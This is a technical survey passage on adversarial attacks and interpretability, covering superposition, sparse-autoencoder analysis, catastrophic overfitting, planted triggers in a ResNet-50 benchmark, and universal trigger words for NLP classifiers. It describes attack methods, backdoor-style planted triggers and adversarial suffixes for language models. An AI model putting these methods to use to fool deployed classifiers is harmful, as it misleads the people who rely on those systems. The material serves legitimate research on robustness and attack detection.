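Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks trained normally with ones trained adversarially at Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active latents reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they know of no other explanation.

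An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on how many features are active at once, as well as on how much they overlap. If a layer has 100 perpendicular features that are all active on every image, it has no superposition, but an autoencoder with 8 active latents would reconstruct it badly. Adversarial training might therefore lower the error by making activations simpler, without reducing overlap.

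They also counted active latents in the standard network on 100,000 images of each kind.

| Stage of the network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active latents in the last stage. We would expect this if the attack worked by activating many interfering features, but perhaps any unusual input that causes large activations does the same. Random noise scaled to cause an equally large change in the last stage would be a good control.

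Gorton and Lewis also couldn't run the best test of the theory on ResNet-18, because they had no way to reduce superposition in the network and see whether it became more robust. They acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability, and that they can't measure how much it contributes.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They first calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation, then define the number of effective features as

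$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 effective features, whereas shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, it reduced the number. The pattern appeared in several types of network, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

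This is a problem for the simple claim that robust networks need less superposition. But $F$ measures how evenly activation is spread over the latents and does not directly measure whether their directions overlap. The two papers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Applying both measures to the same networks would help test this.

### From data to interference to attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) try to predict adversarial attacks. On their account, correlations in the data affect how a network arranges its features, the arrangement determines which features interfere, and the interference determines which perturbations work.

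They start with a synthetic task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. The network maps the input to $h=W_ex$ and gives class $i$ the score $w_i^\top h$. To move from class $s$ to class $t$, the attacker wants to increase

$$(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

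When the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited, the best perturbation is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$. In the trained networks, the direction for class $i$'s evidence nearly matches $w_i$, so the attack changes that evidence in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t-w_s)$.

An example from the paper shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1). If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead has direction (0.71, −0.71), the same attack strongly reduces that evidence. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, so knowing the number of dimensions is not enough to predict the attack.

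PGD perturbations matched the predicted ones with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. We should expect this in a linear network even without superposition, because the formula for the predictions is the gradient of the difference between two scores. Better evidence comes from changing the number of dimensions. When each class had its own dimension, in 1,000 attempts Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack that left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy under attack was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two. The less robust network had fewer classes, so having more classes can't explain its weakness.

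One experiment tested how the data affects the arrangement of features by changing which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

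### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final layer of a vision transformer. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from $s$ to $t$ would affect every other class's score, again as $w_i^\top(w_t-w_s)$. They compared these predictions with how strongly the pixel changes pushed those scores. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255.

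| Dimensions in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, an attack from "truck" to "car" also changed the scores for "horse" and "ship" much as the weights predicted. The same trend appeared in a ResNet-50 and in a network without convolution or attention. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

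Some of the correlation follows from the geometry, because a two-dimensional layer has few directions that lead from one class towards another. Any successful attack must therefore affect the other classes in much the same way. The high correlation shows what else the attack changes, but not that interference makes it succeed.

Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy under attack stays low while clean accuracy rises, and conclude that a lack of capacity does not cause the vulnerability to attack. The overlap between class directions also fell to a fifth of its original value, yet the networks hardly became more robust. Accuracy under attack was 20% of clean accuracy for the narrowest layer and 15% for the widest. Reducing interference at the end of the network was clearly not enough to protect it. The attack may exploit superposition in earlier layers or a different weakness.

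This fits the paper's conclusion that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The synthetic task shows that superposition can make a network vulnerable, but it is still unknown how much of an ordinary image classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### How this differs from non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. If superposition matters, robustness also depends on how a network represents the feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a perpendicular direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. This leads to predictions that the theory of non-robust features does not make:

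- Giving a network more room for its features should make it more robust, even if the data and the task stay the same.
- An attack should affect unrelated classes in a pattern that researchers can calculate from the weights.
- A perturbation should activate unusual combinations of features, even if none of those features is fragile on its own.

The synthetic experiments support the first prediction, but widening the last layer of the image classifiers did not help. The second prediction held when overlap was high. The counts of active latents are consistent with the third prediction but could have other explanations.

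The relabelling experiment is harder for superposition to explain. If features overlapped only by accident, a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn rules that fail on ordinary photographs, as in the earlier example of the corner pixel. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This could explain the result if overlaps reflect real similarities between classes, as Stevinson and colleagues found in networks that placed "cat" near "dog". But these combinations would then partly predict the class in ordinary images, so the two theories would no longer be clear alternatives.

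Critics also argue that if narrow layers force features to overlap, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of similar size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues reportedly found the opposite in 2022. Defenders reply that superposition depends on the total number of features and neurons, so a narrow network need not have more of it. The critics answer that a narrow layer must still hold more information per neuron if it describes the same image. Neither side can settle this without measuring overlap directly, since networks of different shapes may also learn different features.

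### Reading perturbations with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, so it could in principle show what a perturbation activates even if nobody knows what to look for. Before relying on one, researchers should check that its reconstruction preserves the attack. Stevinson and colleagues did this for a CLIP image encoder, using autoencoders with 49,152 latents. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. At layers 2, 5 and 8, accuracy on clean images stayed at 99%, and accuracy on successfully attacked images rose only from 0% to 1% or 2%. The latents therefore contained enough of the perturbation to keep fooling the network. The reconstruction was less reliable at layer 11, where clean accuracy fell to 86% and accuracy on attacked images rose to 11%.

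*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses latents to detect attacks on a model that takes both images and text. Its method, SAEgis, selects the 256 latents whose activity rises most from clean to attacked images and flags any image that activates unusually many of them. A detector that combined three layers worked well even on new kinds of images, such as medical scans. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was 94.4%, versus 82.2% for a similar detector without an autoencoder.

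The results for different layers are more useful for interpretation. When SAEgis selected latents using a recent attack, those from the layer that passes image information to the language model caught 95% of that attack's images on one set of photographs. When it selected latents using an older attack, those from the same layer caught only 35% of the recent attack's images, while those from the first block of the image encoder caught 91%. Different attacks evidently leave similar traces early in the network and diverge later. The early latents may respond to fine texture that many perturbations share, in which case they would reveal that someone altered the image but not why the model gave a wrong answer. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that text attacks can also leave shared traces, with adversarial suffixes made for different language models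 activating overlapping sets of latents.

A large change in a latent doesn't mean that the latent caused the error. Suppose an attack raises one latent by 5 and another by 0.2. If later layers don't use the first, and each unit of the second adds 20 points to the wrong class's score, the whole 4-point increase comes from the second. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues more generally, for language models, that a score based on how latents vary across observed inputs cannot determine the effect of editing them.

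A network can also improve without any obvious change in its latents. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred images, which raised its accuracy on such images from 64.9% to 75.3%. The similarity between its latents for clean images and for blurred versions of the same images barely changed. Blur is not an adversarial perturbation, so the result may not carry over to attacks, but it suggests that measuring overall similarity between latents can miss changes that affect the network's answer.

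The latents may not be the network's features. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one feature into several latents, so an attack that appears to activate ten new features may have activated only one. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

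Researchers can test the role of particular latents by returning them to their values on the clean image while leaving the rest of the attack in place. If the correct answer returns, the attack depended on those latents. Restoring an equal number of other latents that changed by similar amounts would show whether the effect is specific to the ones chosen. To find out whether the network also uses these latents on ordinary images, researchers would have to edit them there and see whether its answers change.

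## Testing perturbations against features known in advance

Nobody has a list of the features that an ordinary image classifier uses. If a perturbation seems to contain feathers, we can't look up whether feathers matter to the network. Researchers get around this by planting a feature in the training data, confirming that the network relies on it, and then checking whether an attack reveals it.

The middle step is necessary because a network can ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly. A perturbation can mislead by leaving out a feature the network uses or by containing one it doesn't.

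### Patterns planted in CIFAR-10

Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less compute than with PGD, but it can fail suddenly. The network becomes more robust at first, then loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a few training iterations. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. As it happens, accuracy on clean images and under FGSM rises, so someone who tested the network only with FGSM would think training was going well.

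Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, suspected that the cause lay in the features of the training images. To test this, they added a pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

$$\tilde x=x+\beta\,v(y).$$

Each class $y$ has its own pattern $v(y)$ of broad light and dark areas, in which every value is $+1$ or $-1$. The pattern's strength $\beta$ was 8/255 in the main experiment, so adding the pattern raised or lowered every colour value by that amount. The budget in adversarial training was 6/255. FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images works at this budget, but with the patterns added, catastrophic overfitting began around the eighth of 30 epochs.

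The networks were tested on images with the correct pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern to find out what they relied on.

| Training | Accuracy with the correct pattern | With no pattern | With another class's pattern | What the network relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Almost perfect | About chance | Almost zero | Patterns |
| PGD | Higher than with no pattern | Above chance | Lower than with no pattern | Patterns and photographs |
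| FGSM, before epoch 8 | Similar to PGD | Similar to PGD | Similar to PGD | Patterns and photographs |
| FGSM, after epoch 8 | High | Falls | Falls | Patterns |

A network needs both sources to be robust at this budget because the photographs interfere with the patterns. Suppose a photograph's own colours happen to contribute −3/255 along its class's pattern. The planted pattern raises the total to 5/255, which has the right sign, but a perturbation of 6/255 against the pattern lowers it to −1/255. A network that used only the pattern would then misclassify the image. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the part of each photograph that overlapped with the patterns, catastrophic overfitting no longer occurred.

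They measured how well each FGSM perturbation $\delta$ lined up with the planted pattern by the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\langle\delta,\,v(y)\rangle}{\|\delta\|_2\,\|v(y)\|_2},$$

averaged over images. If the attack changes every value by the full budget, this is the share of values that it pushes with the pattern minus the share that it pushes against it. An attack that worked only by erasing the pattern would score −1. Random perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image typically score about 0.02 in magnitude.

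Before epoch 8, the perturbations lined up with the planted patterns, which are easy to see in the pictures. After epoch 8, the alignment quickly fell to the level expected between two random vectors, even though the network relied on the patterns more than before. The perturbations' energy also moved from low to high frequencies. The network relied on broad patches of light and dark, but an analyst who had only the spectrum would conclude that it relied on fine detail.

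The formula compares a perturbation only with the correct class's pattern, so it would miss an attack that added the pattern of another class. Such attacks are unlikely to explain the result, because all the planted patterns have low frequencies and the new perturbations do not.

FGSM stopped working on this network because it extrapolates the slope of the loss at the original image, and that slope now changed over very short distances. The curvature of the loss ended up 100 times as high as in the network trained with PGD. We could dismiss the perturbations if every attack had failed this way, but a 50-step PGD attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, and in the pictures its perturbations no longer resemble the planted patterns either. An attack can therefore succeed against a network that relies on a known feature without its perturbations showing that feature. This evidence is weaker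 than the rest because it consists of a few pictures. Computing the alignment for PGD perturbations would settle whether they still match the planted patterns.

Suppose, for example, that a planted pattern gives the correct class a lead of 5 points in every ordinary image. A hundred tiny details each add between −0.1 and 0.1 points, depending on the exact pixel values. In ordinary images these contributions mostly cancel, so the answer depends on the pattern. An attack that pushes all hundred details to their lowest values takes about 10 points off the lead and changes the answer without touching the pattern.

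Nobody would choose to use a network after catastrophic overfitting, and the result may not apply to other networks. On the same images, perturbations for the PGD-trained network matched the planted patterns throughout training, apart from some noise. The mismatch therefore seems to occur with a sharply curved loss, not with planted patterns in general. Such curvature can also arise without planted patterns, since FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 also fails, with a similar jump in curvature. Removing the high frequencies from those images raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 47.0%, but this didn't help at 16/255.

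On a 100-class version of ImageNet with planted patterns, even PGD failed to find adversarial perturbations for networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, showed that these networks were not robust. A researcher who relied on PGD would have had no successful perturbations to interpret.

### A digit and a decoy

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested input gradients, which determine an attack's first step, instead of finished perturbations. They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, whose images each have two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same square with lines through it for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

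The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, which they could do only by using the digit. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the decoy block, almost no answers changed. A gradient map that shows what the network uses should therefore highlight the digit and not the decoy. The maps did this for adversarially trained networks, but they highlighted both blocks for standard networks, including a ResNet-18 and a network without convolutions.

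They suggest that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always in the top block. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and suppressed the decoy. The decoy looked the same in both versions, so its appearance can't have caused the earlier result.

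A smaller version of the task shows why leakage occurs. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the label, and the other nine are 0. A network can solve this by adding up the first five inputs. The gradient of that sum is 1 for each of the five, even though only one of them contains evidence in a given example. Shah and colleagues found equal gradients across these five inputs in a standard network with 10,000 hidden units. They also proved that, for an infinitely wide network, some classifier with the largest possible margin behaves this way.

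An attacker could bring the sum from 1 down to 0 by lowering the input that contains the evidence by 1, a perturbation of Euclidean length 1. Lowering all five inputs by 0.2 has the same effect with a perturbation of length only 0.45. The best attack therefore makes four fifths of its changes to inputs that contain no evidence in this example.

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.35 could shift the simple sum by 1.75, so adversarial training rules it out. One rule that withstands this attack sets inputs smaller than 0.35 in size to 0, shrinks the rest towards 0 by 0.35, and adds up the results. Under attack, the true signal is still at least 0.65, which leaves at least 0.30 after shrinking, while the empty inputs reach at most 0.35 and count as 0. On a clean example, this rule has a gradient of 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. The adversarially trained networks had similar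 gradients.

The standard network's gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since adding evidence in an empty position would change the score. It is a poor guide only when read as a map of the evidence already in the image, which is how people usually read heat maps.

### The same question on real images

Nobody knows in advance which pixels matter in a real photograph, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two datasets, one keeping only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the pixels with large gradients predict the label better than those with small gradients.

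For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten groups, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%. A new network learned less about the label from the pixels to which the original network was most sensitive than from those to which it was least sensitive. For simpler networks, the difference was positive on house numbers, but on pictures of clothing the gradients mostly did no better than a random ranking. Adversarially trained networks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and training with larger perturbations increased those differences.

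This test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The positions of those pixels can also reveal the label. For example, if the gradients of an adversarially trained network follow an object's outline, the outline alone may be enough to recognise the object. BlockMNIST avoids both problems and shows the same contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks, which makes the result on photographs easier to believe.

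### Checking a pattern with real objects

Another approach is to use an attack to find a candidate feature, then test that candidate with unmodified photographs of objects. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues designed attacks for this purpose in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They adjusted the internal representation of an image generator, rather than pixels directly, so that it produced a patch to paste into other images. The patch covered a sixteenth of the image and could look like anything, so it was not a small perturbation. They optimised it to push many different images towards the target class when placed in different positions and randomly transformed, and they penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

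The attack produced patches with coloured circles to make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. An ordinary pixel-based patch for the same task contained fine texture and no clear objects. The circles suggested that the network might classify a bee next to colourful balls as a fly. Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

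The traffic light has the same circles as the adversarial patch but none of the generator's hidden texture, so it helps show whether the part that people recognise is also the part that fools the network. The averaged perturbations left that question open. Pasting an object into an image does not usually fool the network. With real images of a target class as patches, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%.

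This shows that such cases exist, but it does not measure how often they occur. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most attacks and show the six images out of 50 on which the chosen patch worked best. With ten objects and 50 images, some pairs might fool the network by chance. A fairer comparison would also test the same number of objects that do not resemble the adversarial patch and report the results for all 50 images. The paper describes the evaluation as a proof of concept.

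### Can people identify a planted trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a test with known answers. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled, so that it learned 12 triggers. A trigger is a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. There were three types, with four triggers of each:

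- a patch pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog";
- a style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, which leads to "ice cream";
- an object that occurs naturally in the photograph, such as a fork, which leads to "cicada".

They then used nine methods to produce pictures of what makes the network choose each wrong class. None of the methods had access to images containing the triggers. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and tried to identify the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

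| Method | How it makes a picture | How well people did |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Optimises the pixels of a region, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation with waves (two versions) | Optimises an image written as a sum of waves, to activate the target class or inner units | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation with a drawing network, inner units | Optimises a small network that draws the image | In between |
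| Feature visualisation with a drawing network, target class | The same, but activates the target class | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises a patch's pixels over many images and positions | In between |
| Feature-level attack (two versions) | Adjusts an image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Searches for natural images that activate the network much as feature-level patches do | Among the best |

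The best of the nine methods led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. People did slightly better when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the methods worked for styles. If people guessed on the four style triggers, a 49% average would mean they identified the other eight about 67% of the time.

The feature-level attacks did better than the ordinary adversarial patch, although both search for a patch that produces the same wrong answer. The main difference is that the feature-level attacks use an image generator, which tends to produce recognisable objects. This helped here because the planted patches and objects were recognisable too. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives this as a reason to expect strongly constrained pictures to do well. The benchmark doesn't test how such a method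 behaves when the network relies on something unrecognisable. The generator might then still draw an object, and people might mistake it for the feature the network uses.

The surveys also measure only how often people find a trigger that was planted. Running the same methods on a network without the triggers would show how often people choose one anyway. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers are probably easier to find than the faults of real networks, because planting tends to create a very strong link between the trigger and the network's answer.

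They tested heat maps separately, using images that did contain the patch triggers. Most of the 16 methods scored worse than a blank map, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, often beat it. But this is weaker evidence against heat maps than it sounds, because the score was the average distance between the heat map and a map with 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The patch fills about 8% of the image, so a blank map scores 0.08. A heat map with 1 on the patch and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.09, which is worse, even though a person would see the patch immediately.

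### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four secret triggers, all natural objects, which became a challenge in a public competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the five entrants' guesses.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
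| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

RFLA-Gen2, an improved feature-level attack, found all four and beat the earlier record of 49% on the original triggers. TextCAVs also found all four. It turns words into directions in the network's activations and measures how sensitive each class is to those directions, rather than attacking images.

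Both entries compared the network with a clean version that had no triggers. TextCAVs looked for concepts that affected only the altered network, and RFLA-Gen2 looked for differences in the classes that the two networks confused. Someone studying an ordinary network usually has no clean version to compare it with, so these results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

A test with one known feature counts a guess as wrong even if the guess names another feature that the network uses. For example, the potted plant made the network answer "punching bag", and the SNAFUE entry guessed "boxing gloves". Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so the network may well have learned that link from ordinary photographs. The guess would then be right about the network, even though it missed the planted feature. The Prototype Generation team noticed a similar problem when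 they maximised the class score directly, because the class's natural features tended to hide the trigger.

The styles remained undiscovered even though the network responded to them strongly. According to the same report, style triggers produced the intended wrong answer in 82% to 100% of cases, while the four original natural objects, which people could identify, did so in only 31% to 43%. Casper and colleagues suggest that styles may be too hard for current methods to reconstruct or too hard for people to recognise. Showing people perfect examples of each style would distinguish between these explanations.

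### Trigger words and the training data

Text offers a test in which researchers don't have to plant anything, because they can count how often each word occurs with each label. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for words that cause a particular wrong answer when added to any input. Text has no small pixel changes, so the attack replaces whole words. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. If $e$ is the embedding of the current trigger word, the attack looks for the word $e'$ in the vocabulary that minimises

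$$(e'-e)^\top\nabla_e L,$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong answer, averaged over a batch of texts. This estimates how much the swap would lower the loss. The attack makes a swap, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

The main test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or neither (neutral). Earlier work had shown that some words in the second sentence are associated with particular labels. A model can exploit that without comparing the two sentences at all. Wallace and colleagues measured the association by pointwise mutual information:

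$$\operatorname{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}.$$

If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the value is 0 for a word with a third of its occurrences in contradictions and $\log 3$, or about 1.1, for a word that occurs only in contradictions. They added 100 to every count so that a word with only a few occurrences could not reach the top of the list by chance.

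Adding one word to the front of the second sentence often ruined a model's accuracy. The table gives results for one of the three models. The percentile shows how strongly the trigger word is associated with the wrong class, relative to all words.

| Added word | Correct label | Wrong answer sought | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Entailment | Contradiction | 89.46% | 0.15% | 100.0 |
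| never | Entailment | Contradiction | 89.46% | 1.07% | 99.72 |
| sleeps | Neutral | Contradiction | 79.71% | 14.82% | 99.88 |
| joyously | Contradiction | Neutral | 84.80% | 70.93% | 99.78 |

Wallace and colleagues list ten trigger words for each wrong answer. All ten for contradiction rank above the 97th percentile, as do eight for neutral, but only four for entailment. The words "conspicuous", "environments" and "adoptive" rank below the 31st percentile. Random selection would put only about one of the 30 words above the 97th percentile, so the attack found many of the known associations.

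They also ran the test in reverse, adding the words most associated with contradiction to entailment pairs without using an attack. Accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This is better evidence that the model relies on the associations, because the words came from counts in the data and not from the model's gradients. Adding words with average associations would show how much of the fall comes from putting any extra word at the front.

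"Nobody", "never" and "no" are less convincing evidence than "tv", because they can change what a sentence means. A reader might take "nobody a man is outdoors" as a clumsy denial. The trigger words for contradiction also include "cats" and "sleeping", which don't negate anything.

The triggers for entailment may have been less closely tied to the data because attacks towards that answer mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger word can't increase the overlap in every pair of sentences, so this attack can't exploit that feature, however much the models rely on it.

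The results for sentiment, where the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, are harder to judge. Wallace and colleagues barred the attack from using opinion words such as "amazing", the best-known features for this task, because such triggers would be trivial. The attack found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues did not compare these words with the labels in the training reviews, so we can't tell whether the triggers reflect associations in the data or quirks of the model.

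Another sentiment model read words letter by letter, and the attack could add any four characters. The meaningless strings of letters and symbols it found reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 52%. Such strings presumably never occur in real reviews, so they would play no part in the model's ordinary answers, like the corner pixel in the earlier example.

### When attacks found the known feature

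| Known feature | Found | Missed or blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in CIFAR-10 | PGD training; FGSM training before catastrophic overfitting | FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting |
| Digit in BlockMNIST | Adversarially trained networks; standard networks if the digit is always in the same block | Standard networks if the digit can be in either block |
| Planted triggers | Patches and natural objects, by some methods | Styles, by every method |
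| Word associations in SNLI | Most trigger words for contradiction and neutral | Many trigger words for entailment |

An attack searches for the smallest allowed change that alters the model's answer. It found the known feature when changing that feature was the smallest such change. After catastrophic overfitting, changing tiny details required a smaller change, and in BlockMNIST, so did spreading the change over both blocks. Adversarial training helps because it makes many of the alternatives require larger changes. For entailment, the likely obstacle was that the attack could not change the overlap between two sentences at all.

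Researchers can look for signs of some of these failures in an ordinary network. If FGSM rarely succeeds but PGD with the same budget almost always does, the loss is probably sharply curved, and the perturbations may reveal little about the features the network ordinarily uses. Leakage like that in BlockMNIST is harder to notice, because the attack works normally and the highlighted regions do contain evidence in other images. Blacking out a highlighted region in the unattacked image, as Shah and colleagues did with the decoy, shows whether the network's answer for that image depends on the region.

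## What a picture of an attack cannot establish

Papers on attacks often print a heat map for the original image and another for the attacked image. The bright area covers the object in the first map and lies somewhere else in the second. This shift doesn't support the common conclusion that the attack worked by diverting the model's attention, because the bright area can move for several other reasons.

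Two papers make this kind of argument. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) pastes thin coloured rectangles over about 2% of an image, which fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of 500 ImageNet photographs. In several examples the bright area of the heat map often moved away from the main object, and the paper suggests that the rectangles influence the model's "attention patterns". *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only the pixels along two crossing lines, about 1% of the image, and lowered one CLIP model's accuracy from 97% to 30%. The model's heat maps became more diffuse or moved off the object. The paper says that the perturbation redirects attention towards the background, and connects this with the fall in accuracy.

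Both papers use Grad-CAM. For a class $t$ with score $z_t$, it computes

$$H_u=\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_q \alpha_q A_u^q\Big),\qquad \alpha_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A_u^q},$$

where $A_u^q$ is the activation of channel $q$ at position $u$ of a layer's grid, and $N$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_q$ measures how strongly the score for $t$ responds to channel $q$. In the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, the result is the local class score without its constant, rescaled and with negative values set to zero. ResNet-50 has no attention layers, so "attention" is only a metaphor for this map.

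Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, use an image generator to attack pictures that contain a main subject and a second object in the background, the "carrier". They also print Grad-CAM maps, but are more careful, writing that these do not "establish causal contribution". In one example, they attacked pictures of a cat with a minivan in the background, trying to get the model to classify them as "ambulance". One version of the attack gave "ambulance" a probability of 97.8%, while another left it in third place. The map for "ambulance" was brightest on the minivan in both cases, so the position of the brightest area doesn't tell us whether the attack succeeded.

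### The second map may explain a different class

Gupta and colleagues' first map explains the model's original answer, and their second explains its new, wrong answer. The two maps would usually differ even if both came from the same unaltered image.

Suppose a network divides an image into a left and a right half, and averages the local scores for each class.

| Image | "Dog", left and right | "Cat", left and right | Average for "dog" | Average for "cat" |
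|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Attacked | 4.8 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The attack weakened the evidence for "dog" on the left half of the image and changed nothing on the right. The map for the new answer, "cat", is brightest on the right, but it was the same before the attack. Comparing it with the map for the original answer, "dog", which is brightest on the left, can give the false impression that the model switched from using the left half to using the right.

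Comparing maps for the same class avoids this problem but can hide the change that caused the error. If we rescale each "dog" map so that its highest value is 1, the values are 1 and 0.17 before the attack and 1 and 0.21 afterwards, so the maps look nearly identical. A better picture would show the "dog" score minus the "cat" score without rescaling. This difference falls from 4 to 2.8 on the left and stays at −3 on the right, which shows where the attack acted. "Dog" scores higher than "cat" overall when the average difference is positive, and the attack lowers that average from 0.5 to −0.1.

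### Attention weights must add up to one

A transformer's attention layers give each part of the image a weight and take a weighted sum of the information from all parts. Researchers can read these weights directly. The softmax function turns raw numbers, called logits, into weights that add up to one, so a part of the image can gain weight just because another part has lost it.

Suppose three parts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An attack lowers only the first part's logit until its weight is 0.2. The other two must now share 0.8 in the same ratio as before, so their weights rise to 0.48 and 0.32. Nothing about those parts has changed. In general, if the attacked region's total weight falls from $m$ to $m'$ and no other logit changes, every other weight $a_j$ becomes

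$$a'_j=a_j\,\frac{1-m'}{1-m}.$$

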